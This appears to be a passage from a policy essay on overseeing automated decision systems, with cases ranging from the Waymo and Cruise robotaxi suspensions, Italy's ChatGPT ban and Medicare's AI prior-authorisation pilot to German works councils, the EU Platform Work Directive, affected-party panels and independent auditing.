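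The DMV normally has to give 30 days' notice of a restriction, but it can skip the notice if it finds an imminent hazard, as it did here. The company then has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days. The hearing officer is the DMV's director or a member of its staff, so the DMV reviews its own decision, much as an insurer does when it hears appeals against its own denials. But the restriction stays in force during the hearing. Unlike an insurer, which saves money while a patient's appeal is open, Waymo loses freeway business until it persuades the DMV, so it has a reason to fix the cars quickly.

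The California order did not apply in other states, but Waymo also stopped driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami, Austin and its other markets. It told reporters that it wanted to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The company may have acted out of caution, or to avoid similar orders elsewhere. It had not paused nationwide after the eight earlier incidents in October and early November, which suggests that the regulator's decision influenced the pause.

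### Cruise and the missing 20 feet

Other drivers and road crews could see Waymo's cars in the closed lanes, and one driver filmed the car that tried to pass the police. Regulators have a harder job when the company holds the best record of what happened.

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, which General Motors controlled. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It did not detect her underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet. Cruise's written report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator, left out the dragging, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Employees had tried to show NHTSA a video that morning, but the part with the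 dragging failed to play. They gave the agency a copy the same day, but Cruise did not correct its report, even when it filed another one ten days after the crash.

The DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gives two main reasons, that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV wrote in its order to Cruise that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise disputed this and said it had shown the DMV the full video. If the DMV was right, the suspension depended on one regulator sharing information with another.

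Cruise soon stopped operating its driverless cars nationwide, and General Motors ended its funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000 over the false report, and prosecutors deferred the charge. The fine was small for a company that had spent billions, and losing its permits hurt Cruise far more. The suspension did not directly benefit the injured woman, who reached a separate settlement with the company.

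### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Chatbots do not need a permit, but a data protection authority can still stop one by forbidding its operator to process what users type. On 30 March 2023 Italy's authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for training its models on personal data and told people too little about it. It also criticised ChatGPT's false statements about real people and its lack of an age check. OpenAI then blocked ChatGPT in Italy.

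In April the Garante published the changes it wanted, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April, four weeks after the ban. By then OpenAI had:

- published a fuller explanation of the personal data it used for training
- given people in Europe a form to object to that use, even if they had never used ChatGPT
- let people ask it to delete false information about them, since it said it could not yet correct such errors
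- asked Italian users to confirm that they were over 18, or over 13 with a parent's consent

Four weeks is fast for a dispute with a foreign company, and some of the changes helped people outside Italy. But all the changes concerned the terms on which OpenAI offered the model, and OpenAI did not have to retrain it. If ChatGPT had invented a criminal record for someone, that person could ask for help without being sure that the model would stop doing so.

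The ban also worked because OpenAI wanted to return to Italy. In January 2025 the Garante issued a similar order against the Chinese developer DeepSeek, which had told it that DeepSeek did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores, but the Garante had little leverage left. South Korea's regulator did better. It got DeepSeek to suspend new downloads in February, and the app returned in April after the company revised its privacy policy.

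### Market surveillance under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act gives national market surveillance authorities a similar power over high-risk systems, a class that should include the algorithm in Ines's case. Under Article 79, an authority that suspects a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate the system. If it finds a breach of the Act, it orders the developer or the deployer to correct the system, withdraw it from sale or recall it, which can include disabling copies already in use. The authority sets a deadline of at most 15 working days. If the company does nothing, the authority can ban or restrict the system in its own country. It must then tell the European Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified.

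Article 82 goes further by letting an authority demand changes to a high-risk system that meets every requirement of the Act but still endangers people's health, safety or rights. This could matter for the deduction for adult children, which the software applies as its designers intended. An authority could argue that the deduction discriminates against parents or leaves frail people without essential care. But if a national statute requires the deduction, changing the software would put the council in breach of that statute, which the authority cannot change.

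A second group of bodies protects fundamental rights under Article 77. These are existing institutions such as equality bodies, data protection authorities and ombudsmen. Ireland's list of nine includes its national Ombudsman and its Human Rights and Equality Commission. They can obtain the documents that the Act requires companies to keep on high-risk systems. If the documents don't settle whether a system has violated someone's rights, they can ask the market surveillance authority to organise a technical test. Australia's Ombudsman had no such arrangement when it investigated the aged-care algorithm, and never established how often the tool was wrong. The Act doesn't let an Article 77 body halt a system itself, so the body has to persuade the market surveillance authority to act or use any powers it has under other laws.

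These procedures have applied since 2 August 2026, but the main requirements for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Until then, the authorities can enforce other parts of the Act, such as its bans on certain practices, but they have few rules for judging a care algorithm. Article 77 bodies have a right to documents that developers mostly do not have to write yet. Whether authorities can already use Article 82 depends on whether any system is legally high-risk before the postponed rules start, which is the same dispute that affects the right to an explanation.

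Staffing is also uncertain. Governments had until 2 August 2025 to name their market surveillance authorities, and many missed the deadline. The Act requires them to provide enough staff with expertise in AI, data protection and fundamental rights, but it sets no minimum number. It makes no similar demand for the Article 77 bodies, so an equality body may get its new task without any new money. (Powers over general-purpose models belong to the European Commission and follow separate rules.)

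### When the state gains from a refusal

Waymo, Cruise and OpenAI are private companies, and the regulators had no financial stake in their success. A council's care algorithm is different because the council and the market surveillance authority belong to the same state. The AI Act requires the authorities to be independent, but lets each country decide how far they can fine public bodies. Such fines can be weak anyway. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax administration €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data on people who claimed childcare benefits, but this only moved money from one public account to another, years after the families had lost their benefits.

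Medicare's WISeR programme is a current example of a government gaining when coverage is refused. On 1 January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, extended advance-approval requirements in government-run Medicare to more than a dozen kinds of procedure in six states. The procedures include steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulation and some spinal surgery. Private companies screen the requests, and CMS invited them to use AI.

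The companies' pay depends on "requests that did not result in a paid claim", according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress (quoted in Hanson, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). In effect, they can earn a share of what Medicare saves. CMS benefits too, because it would otherwise have paid for the treatment. As safeguards, a human clinician must review every denial, and the company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

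The second safeguard depends on someone appealing, which Medicare makes difficult. A patient cannot appeal a refusal of advance approval. Her doctor can resubmit the request or ask to discuss it with a clinician at the company. Otherwise the doctor must treat her first and submit a bill, and the normal appeals process starts only if Medicare refuses to pay it. Another Medicare contractor hears the first appeal, and a separate, independent contractor hears the second. After that the case can go to an administrative law judge, then Medicare's appeals council, then a federal court. Most of these reviewers are independent of the company that refused the request, but the patient reaches them only if somebody is willing to risk the cost of the treatment.

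Suppose a company earns $1,000 for each refusal and wrongly refuses 100 operations. If five patients have the operation anyway and win their appeals, the company returns $5,000 in fees and keeps $95,000. Taking back the fee removes the incentive only if nearly every wrongly refused patient appeals. A penalty of $20,000 for each lost appeal would cancel the gain in this example, as would paying the company the same fee whether it approves or refuses a request.

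### What is known about WISeR's results

A study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, published in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026, compared the six states with others over the first six months. Spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% relative to the other states, and the other targeted services fell by about 20%, according to *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026). Use of services outside the programme did not change significantly. The data included patients who were not on Medicare, so the effect on Medicare patients may have been larger.

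Levin-Scherz describes the procedures as low-value care that might still help some patients. This supports the government's claim that the programme cuts spending on doubtful treatments. But the study does not show which patients went without, so a 20% fall could mean that they missed mostly useless operations or that they missed many useful ones too.

Most of the evidence about the refusals comes from programme records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued to obtain. EFF released about 1,000 pages in September. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes widespread delays and denials in these records, along with reports of harm to patients. In October, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) used a second batch to argue for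 stricter legal limits on such systems. Complaint records can't give an error rate, but they show that the problems went beyond a few cases.

The October records also contain the best evidence in CMS's favour. Between January and March, the agency wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned, and demanded corrections. The government gains from refusals, yet within weeks it challenged the contractors who made them. It had reasons to, since angry doctors and patients could cause the pilot to fail. But the public learned of the letters only because of the lawsuit, seven months after the last one.

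CMS can correct its contractors, but it is poorly placed to judge whether the programme should continue, because it designed the programme and benefits from the savings. No outside regulator has that job. Congress could end the pilot, but *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot* (Olsen, 2026) reports that the Senate voted along party lines in July against doing so. Such a vote shows whether a majority supports the policy, but it is little evidence of whether the refusals are correct.

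### What a suspension costs

Stopping a system can also hurt people, and Waymo has the strongest case for making that argument. Waymo calculates that over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers, and 95% fewer with serious injuries. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, cautioned that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from older miles may be a poor guide to today's cars. Independent figures also favour Waymo, but by a smaller margin. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* reported that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, counted 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) reported that the gap ranged from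 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco.

At these rates, a suspension that moved a million miles from Waymo to average human drivers would lead to nearly three extra crashes. The freeway ban probably causes far fewer, because Waymo still gives more than half a million rides a week on city streets, and some passengers will take a slower Waymo instead. Most of Waymo's recorded miles were probably also on city streets, so its advantage on freeways may be larger or smaller.

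A good average safety record also doesn't resolve the DMV's complaint. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the eleven incidents in closed lanes, but these incidents endanger road workers, who never chose to ride in the cars and might be at greater risk even while everyone else is safer.

Italy's ban on ChatGPT let economists measure how a suspension affects users' productivity. In 2023 David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that programmers in Italy produced about half as much on the code-sharing site GitHub in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered as many people found ways around it. A later version of their study, with more than 36,000 users in Italy and other countries, found that experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. The ban therefore reduced some users' productivity for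 a short time and may not have harmed others.

Regulators can reduce these drawbacks by issuing a narrower order. Rules that California approved in April 2026 let the DMV limit a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Local emergency officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The DMV's order to Waymo covers only freeways, though the department could apparently take all of the company's cars off California's roads. An open federal recall of the driving software is grounds for immediate suspension, and the November recalls cover Waymo's entire fleet.

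A narrow order could make an even bigger difference in Ines's council. The deduction takes three hours of care a week from each of 300 clients, or 900 hours in total. Suppose a regulator suspends the whole algorithm, and staff fall behind because they have to set budgets by hand. If 120 new applicants each go without the usual 10 hours, they lose 1,200 hours a week while the backlog lasts, and existing clients gain nothing until somebody recalculates their budgets. An order to switch off the deduction and recalculate the 300 budgets would restore the 900 hours without creating a backlog. But the regulator can write such an order only if it has seen the formula and knows which part is at fault.

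## Panels of affected people and their representatives

The council's clients could tell a regulator a lot about which part of the formula is at fault. Many of the 300 who lost hours to the deduction for adult children know that their child never visits, which the council's data doesn't show. An affected-party panel is made up of people the system makes decisions about, or representatives they have chosen, and has an ongoing say in how the deployer uses the system. It mostly deals with rules rather than single cases, and its members openly have a stake in the result.

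Panels differ greatly in strength. In Ines's council, a panel might have any of four powers over the deduction for adult children:

- **Consultation.** The council asks for the panel's opinion and then does as it likes.
- **Advice that must be answered.** The council may still refuse, but it has to give the panel its reasons.
- **Veto.** The council can't introduce a new rule without the panel's consent.
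- **Joint decision.** Neither side can set the rule alone, and somebody neutral settles a deadlock.

A veto only blocks changes, so a panel that gained one today could stop the council from adding a second deduction but couldn't remove the first. With joint decision, the panel could reopen the existing rule and take it to the neutral party if the council refused to change it.

Some laws don't even call for consultation. A recital of the EU AI Act, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, says only that employers should inform workers and their representatives before using high-risk AI, where other laws don't already require this.

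### What a panel knows and whom it speaks for

The case for a panel is that people harmed by errors know about them and gain nothing from hiding them. The second claim is safer, because a panel of clients, unlike the council, has no reason to leave a budget too low. The first holds for only some errors. Ines knows that she can't climb stairs, but someone rejected by a hiring algorithm doesn't know who else applied, and each of the 300 clients might think their case was a one-off until somebody compared the budgets. A panel needs access to records to make that comparison.

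The argument also depends on a dozen members being able to speak for everyone else. People who volunteer for a care panel are probably healthier and more confident than Ines, who needs help to get dressed. Members have their own interests too. Dropping the deduction would take 900 more hours of care a week, and if the budget is fixed, those hours could instead have given 10 hours each to 90 new applicants, who aren't on the panel. Current clients may notice errors that hurt them sooner than errors in their favour.

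Two other, more practical objections are that members may lack the expertise to question a formula and that they may get tired. A council has staff paid to attend every meeting, and it can wait for unpaid volunteers to stop coming. Money would solve much of this, since a panel could hire a statistician and pay its members for their time. Germany has required employers to cover such costs for decades.

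### How German works councils share decisions

Employees in a German workplace with at least five staff can elect a works council, an in-house body separate from the trade unions. The CHRO Association, which represents heads of personnel, warns employers that co-determination is "a veto right, not a consultation right". Under the terms used above, however, co-determination is a joint decision, because a deadlock goes to a board whose ruling binds both sides.

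Under the Works Constitution Act, co-determination covers the introduction and use of technical devices designed to monitor employees' behaviour or performance. German courts have long read "designed to" broadly, to include any device capable of monitoring people, whatever the employer intends. This covers much workplace AI, since most systems that record employees' actions can also be used to assess their performance.

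The procedure has six steps:

1. The employer tells the works council about its plans in good time, including any plan to use AI, and supplies the documents.
2. The works council can call in an expert. It normally has to show that it needs one, but the law takes the need for granted when it has to assess AI.
3. The two sides negotiate. If they reach a works agreement, it binds the employer directly.
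4. If they fail, either side can go to a conciliation board. Each names the same number of members, and they agree on an independent chair. A labour court appoints the chair if they can't.
5. The board votes without the chair at first. If the vote is tied, it discusses the matter again and the chair votes too.
6. The board's ruling replaces the agreement. Either side has two weeks to challenge it in court for exceeding the board's powers.

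The board's ordinary members are openly partisan. Koch explains in *Die Einigungsstelle nach dem BetrVG* that each side picks its members freely and the other can't reject them for bias. Only the chair has to be impartial, which normally rules out the employer's staff and close relatives, as well as officials of employers' associations or unions. The chair's independence matters most because the chair's vote decides a tie.

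Neither side gains by staying away from a conciliation board. If the employer names no members or they don't turn up, the chair and the works council's members decide without them, and the employer is bound by the result. Social media platforms, by contrast, don't have to comply when they lose before Europe's appeal bodies. A conciliation board must also weigh the needs of the business, so it can rule against the works council.

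The board can also decide some individual cases. If an employee complains of unfair treatment and the employer rejects the complaint, the works council can take it to the board. This could help an employee who keeps getting the worst shifts from scheduling software. Complaints about a legal entitlement, such as unpaid wages, go to the courts instead.

### Costs and delays

The employer pays for the board. In one dispute described by Germany's Federal Labour Court, the Bundesarbeitsgericht (2021), the board met twice in 2015 and ended with an agreement. The chair billed €5,100 before tax for 17 hours, or €300 an hour. Members from outside the firm are also paid, often 70% of the chair's fee, so two of them would have added about €7,000. The works council's lawyer had insisted on outsiders, alleging that the employer had tried to influence works council members. A court in Hesse once accepted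 a much higher fee, €25,000, for a board that sat for just over 13 hours.

The cost of conciliation affects even disputes that never reach a board. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, a foundation linked to the trade unions, tells works councils that they can bargain harder where co-determination applies, because they can threaten the employer with this cost. A works council could use the same threat to win concessions unrelated to the software.

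Setting up a board can take as long as its hearings. In a dispute over working hours, the Arbeitsgericht München (2021) set one up on 13 September. The employer appealed, and discussion of working hours could not begin until three months later, on 13 December, when the Landesarbeitsgericht München (2021) kept the board but replaced its chair.

Negotiations over new IT systems also typically take months, according to GÖRG's *No mandatory co-determination in relation to data protection*. GÖRG is a law firm that welcomes limits on works councils, so it has reason to stress the delay. Its example is a staff records system called "HCM – People Engine". The employer and the works council could agree on the system only in conciliation. The works council then challenged the result in court because the result had no specific rules on data protection, and lost in December 2024.

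But a delay here usually hurts the employer rather than the people the system would affect. A Medicare Advantage patient goes without care while she appeals, whereas German employees keep working as before while their employer and works council argue about a new tool. The works council can also ask a court to stop an employer that introduces the tool before the dispute is resolved. The delay does hurt employees if the tool would have made their work safer or easier.

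### Works councils and AI

There is less evidence about AI than about older software, and most of it concerns whether works councils get a say at all. In January 2024 a Hamburg court decided the first known case on ChatGPT. The employer had let staff use ChatGPT voluntarily through private accounts, and the works council asked the court to make the employer block the site. Keßenich reports in *First Judgement on the Rights of Works Councils when Employees use AI* that the employer didn't need the works council's consent. According to the legal blog Employment Law Worldview, the court saw ChatGPT as a tool for doing the work, which falls outside the works council's control over workplace conduct. The court also rejected the claim that the employer had introduced a monitoring device, because the employer couldn't see what staff typed into their private accounts.

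The ruling has little bearing on AI that makes decisions about employees. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026) advises employers that a tool for choosing whom to make redundant may also trigger a co-determination right over selection guidelines, while an assistant that drafts text normally wouldn't. It adds that conciliation over whether and how to use an AI tool often delays a project substantially. This suggests that works councils have real power over AI, but not that employees get better decisions as a result.

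Many employees in Germany have no works council. In the mid-2010s, only about a tenth of eligible workplaces had one, though these tended to be large and employed 43% of workers in the west and 33% in the east. Couriers have particular difficulty forming one. Simmons & Simmons' *No works council election for app/AI organisations* describes rulings by regional courts in Cologne and Schleswig-Holstein that a delivery area without local management can't elect its own works council. Instructions from an app don't count as management. A company can therefore weaken its couriers' claim to a local works council by replacing their local managers with software.

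Works councils also represent only the people who already work for the company. A hiring tool's errors mainly harm rejected applicants, who cannot vote for the council.

### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), covers people who get work through apps such as Uber and Deliveroo. About 43 million people in the EU do such work, according to Simet and Bacciarelli's *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (2026).

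Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account. The platform must employ enough people to oversee its automated systems and give them the training and authority to override decisions. It may not dismiss or discipline them for doing this job. The same protection would suit in-house reviewers everywhere. Article 11 gives workers a right to written reasons, a contact person to discuss the decision with, and a review.

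The platform carries out that review itself and has two weeks to answer a request. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of making it, or pay compensation. But a courier who asks for a review ten days after losing her account may not get an answer until day 24, after the deadline for correction has passed.

The directive could still have changed the Amsterdam case in which Uber failed to show that its fraud team's review was more than symbolic. A platform must now give written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect, and a court can order the platform to disclose evidence. The directive also requires countries to provide impartial dispute resolution, so a worker has recourse if the in-house review fails.

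Workers' representatives get a role at several points:

- The platform must give them detailed information about its systems before it uses or changes them, including the main factors in a decision and how much each one counts.
- They take part in an evaluation of the systems' effects at least every two years.
- The platform must consult them on major changes. Under an older EU law that governs such consultations, they can obtain a reasoned response to their opinion.
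- They can hire an expert, at the platform's expense if it has more than 250 workers in the country.
- They can request reviews and bring legal proceedings for individual workers, where national law allows it.

In effect, the representatives give advice that the platform must answer. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights, the platform must take the steps needed to prevent it from happening again, which can include changing the system or ending its use. But the platform leads the evaluation, and the representatives can't overrule its findings.

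The directive gives fewer rights to the representatives of people who are genuinely self-employed. These representatives can receive information and request reviews, but have no right to take part in the evaluation or to be consulted on new systems. A platform therefore has one more reason to insist that its couriers run their own businesses. The directive also makes this harder to claim, because it presumes that couriers are employees if the facts show that the platform directs and controls them.

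EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put all this into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so (Haász, 2026, *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*). Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of it, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Germany had not published a draft by late September (Eurofound, 2026, *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*). Unions warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour law in the process (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*), although the directive states that it does not justify doing so. Most couriers therefore still have no national law giving them the right to a human decision on their account, and nobody can yet say how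 well that right works.

### Panels that advise police forces and cities

Outside the workplace, most panels can only advise. West Midlands Police and its elected commissioner set up an ethics committee in 2019 to review the force's data science projects. Its members are mainly experts in fields such as law and computing, rather than people the police might flag. It publishes its advice, and the chief constable and the commissioner decide what to do with it.

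The committee's clearest success concerned a model meant to predict who would commit their first serious offence with a gun or knife within two years. In 2020 the developers found a coding error and learned that the model was far less accurate than they had believed. The committee unanimously opposed continuing with it in that form, and the project stopped. The police gave up little by following this advice, because the model did not work. A case in which the committee opposed an accurate model that the force wanted to keep would be a better test of its influence.

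Oakland, California, has a Privacy Advisory Commission made up of residents appointed by the mayor and council members. Since 2018, the police and other departments have had to bring it any proposed surveillance technology, along with a policy for its use and a report on its likely effects. The commission makes a recommendation, and the city council then votes in public. On the commission's advice, the council banned the city's use of facial recognition in 2019 and predictive policing in early 2021. But in 2025 the commission opposed a contract worth about $2.25 million for licence plate cameras from Flock Safety, partly because it feared that federal immigration agents would get the data. The council approved the contract that December by seven votes to one.

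There doesn't seem to be a reliable count of how often either body's advice was followed. Oakland's arrangement is better in one respect, because the commission advises elected politicians who can refuse the police, while the West Midlands committee advises the force that wants the tool and the commissioner responsible for it. But the politicians also want lower crime, and when they thought the cameras would help, the commission could only make them say so in public.

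### How groups win without formal power

Many affected people have no panel and must find other ways to pressure a deployer. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studies 43 disputes in which people made specific demands of an organisation that built, used or governed AI. The cases come from an incident database, earlier research and press reports, and the paper codes each one by who complained, how the organisation responded and what changed.

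Groups did best when the harm was visible, somebody was clearly responsible and the organisation had an easy alternative. In 2020, British students got the government to drop an algorithm that had set their A-level grades, and teachers' assessments were available to replace it. People affected by Stanford University's formula for distributing Covid vaccines also won their dispute, and both disputes ended within the year they began.

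Two American cases are closer to Ines's. In Arkansas, an algorithm cut home care substantially for nearly half of the people it assessed. Officials pointed to those who had gained hours and called the tool more objective than human assessors. After lawsuits, the state restored benefits and paid compensation, but it resisted an audit of the system. Idaho claimed that its formula for disability care budgets was a trade secret. People whose budgets were cut then argued that they had been denied a fair chance to contest the cuts, and in 2017 they won a settlement requiring the state to replace the formula. The state still hadn't fully carried out the settlement by 2026, fourteen years after the dispute began.

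Pi and colleagues conclude that the factors can't substitute for one another. Even a large, well-organised coalition can fail if nobody can enforce its demands, and enforcement matters most after a group has won. The study covers disputes that became public, so it probably misses groups that gave up early and can't show how often such efforts succeed. But it shows why a formal panel might be worth having. The Idaho claimants had to sue to question a formula, whereas a German employer would have to explain such a formula to its works council before using it.

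### A fraud filter

Panels are easiest to justify when the same people receive most of a system's benefits and harms. They are much harder to justify for a benefit fraud filter, because all taxpayers share the savings while a few claimants suffer from the errors. The Dutch childcare benefits algorithm, one of the 43 cases, treated foreign and dual nationality as risk factors, so its errors fell on people who were already easy to outvote.

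Suppose a city with a million taxpayers pays benefits of €1,000 a month to 10,000 people. A filter flags 500 of them, and the city stops their payments for two months while it investigates. It finds that 150 were committing fraud that would otherwise have gone on for four months, so the filter saves €600,000, or 60 cents per taxpayer. The other 350 did nothing wrong, and each has gone without €2,000.

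A panel of twelve randomly chosen claimants would include one of the 350 who were wrongly flagged only about a third of the time, and a panel of twelve random taxpayers almost never would. The city could instead fill the panel with people it had wrongly flagged. They would know what the filter does to an honest family, but if they had a veto, they might block any filter, even one that made very few mistakes. A majority of taxpayers, by contrast, might accept almost any filter.

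Joint decision works better if the two sides argue about the terms of the filter. The panel could propose that payments continue during the investigation. That would reduce the savings to €300,000, because the 150 fraudsters would be paid for two more months, but none of the 350 would miss a payment. The city might reply that it rarely recovers money from fraudsters, and a neutral chair could then decide. The chair would also have to protect taxpayers' interests if the city argued their case badly. This adapts the German model and would need a law to make the chair's decision binding on an elected government.

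Amsterdam gave affected people a weaker role. The city built a model called Smart Check to pick out welfare applications for investigation, and consulted an advisory council that included welfare recipients. The council opposed the model, as MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw reported in 2025. The city ran a pilot in 2023 anyway. The developers had corrected an earlier bias against people with a migration background, but in the pilot the model wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often than others. The welfare recipients had been right to distrust the model, but the city dropped it because of the pilot's results rather than the council's opposition.

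## Independence and capture

Every outside body needs somebody to appoint its members, pay them and send them files. If that somebody is the deployer, the body may be outside in name only. Suppose Ines's council answers its critics by setting up an independent panel to hear appeals about care budgets. An outsider could check six things to find out how independent the panel is:

- **Appointment and dismissal.** If council leaders choose the members and can remove them early, a member who allows too many appeals may not last long.
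- **Pay.** A council that sets the panel's budget every year can cut it after an expensive ruling.
- **Choice of reviewer.** Some members will be stricter than others, so whoever decides which of them hears Ines's appeal can influence the result.
- **Control of the record.** The panel may not notice that a hospital letter is missing if the council decides what goes in the file.
- **Later jobs.** A member who hopes to work for the council or its software supplier has a reason not to annoy them.
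- **Publication.** If the panel can't publish its decisions, the 288 clients who never complained won't learn that other people have won back the same three hours.

Some evidence supports the worry about later jobs. The economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to the law firms that later hired them.

### Capture, deference and ignorance

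Capture occurs when an overseer comes to serve those it oversees. George Stigler's classic explanation, in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), is that an industry has much more to gain from a friendly regulator than any one member of the public has to lose. If a lenient rule is worth £10 million to a company and costs a million customers £12 each, the company can afford lobbyists, but no customer will spend a day fighting the rule. Later writers described subtler routes to capture. Overseers who get most of their information from an industry and spend their careers among its staff may come to see problems as the industry does.

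An overseer that sides with the deployer isn't necessarily captured. Suppose the panel upholds Ines's 8 hours even though she can't climb stairs. Its members may want to please the council, which is capture. They may think she is probably right but defer to the assessor. Or they may never have seen her doctor's letter.

These problems need different remedies. Changing who appoints and pays the members should reduce capture, but it won't help a panel that never saw the doctor's letter. That panel needs a right to records and staff who know what to ask for. A deferential panel needs a legal standard that requires it to decide the case afresh.

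A second opinion on a sample of cases can help identify the fault. Suppose another reviewer redoes 100 of the panel's cases and disagrees with 20 of its decisions. If the panel favoured the council in ten of those 20 and clients in the other ten, it was probably careless or badly informed. If it favoured the council in 19, capture or deference is more likely, although the council may also have left out documents that hurt its case. The panel's written reasons might show whether it thought it had the power to disagree.

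### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that independence changes what reviewers do comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire auditors, who visit three times a year, measure emissions and report to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors themselves. They paid about 24,000 rupees per audit on average (roughly $480 at the time). A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory involved, cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were probably skipping measurements.

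For two years from 2009, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They picked about half of 473 factories at random and changed four things:

1. Each factory had to use an auditor whom the researchers had assigned at random.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool instead of a fee from the factory.
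3. Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

At the other factories, which kept the old system, auditors reported that only 7% exceeded the limit for airborne particles from boiler chimneys. When the engineers repeated the measurements, 59% of the readings were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 of every 100 readings falsely showed a factory within the limit. Under the new system, this fell to about 5.

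Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the factories that hadn't chosen them. The improvement therefore didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of this difference, and capping the highest readings shrinks the estimate by a third to a half. The reduction came mainly from water pollution at the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. This is probably because the regulator rarely took severe action over small violations. It threatened closure or cut off the electricity in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was only slightly too high, so most factories risked little by reporting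 honestly.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised that part. They also argue that the changes depend on each other, because a factory can bribe an auditor it didn't choose if there are no repeat visits, and even an auditor who expects a repeat visit can gain from a reputation for leniency if auditors aren't assigned at random.

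Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors statewide in 2015. Software now picks the auditor so that neither auditors nor regulators can, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The revised scheme the regulator approved in 2012 also included fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors, according to 3ie (2019), which supported the research. National rules now require random selection too, according to Down To Earth's *India notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025 to bolster environmental compliance & governance* (2025). But the gains may not last. Duflo and colleagues warned that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors, and two years was too short to find out.

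### From factories to AI decisions

A public body could copy much of this for people who review AI decisions by assigning them to cases at random, paying them from a levy on deployers and having someone else redo a fifth of their cases. This should work well for factual errors, because a second assessor can watch Ines try the stairs. It is harder to check whether she needs 11 hours of care or 14. Two honest reviewers might disagree about that, and a bonus for matching the second reviewer would reward the first for guessing the second's answer.

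The experiment also didn't test the effects of deference or ignorance. Gujarat's auditors already knew how to measure pollution and had the authority to report it, whereas someone reviewing an algorithm may lack both the skill and the authority. The auditors couldn't order factories to stop polluting, and the factories apparently cleaned up because the regulator could shut them down. Honest reports about a faulty algorithm might therefore change little if nobody had the power to act on them.

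### When one side knows the arbitrators

Letting both sides help choose the reviewer can favour the side that has done it before. American brokers almost always require customers to take disputes to arbitration, where a private decision-maker gives a binding ruling. The industry's regulator, FINRA, draws up a random list of arbitrators, and each side strikes out a limited number of names.

*Arbitration with Uninformed Consumers* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2025) studied about 5,000 of these disputes from 1998 to 2019. Some arbitrators were consistently harder on customers. An arbitrator who was one standard deviation friendlier to the industry awarded 14 percentage points less of the sum claimed, or $33,600 less in a median case. Industry-friendly arbitrators were 50% more likely to be chosen than consumer-friendly ones.

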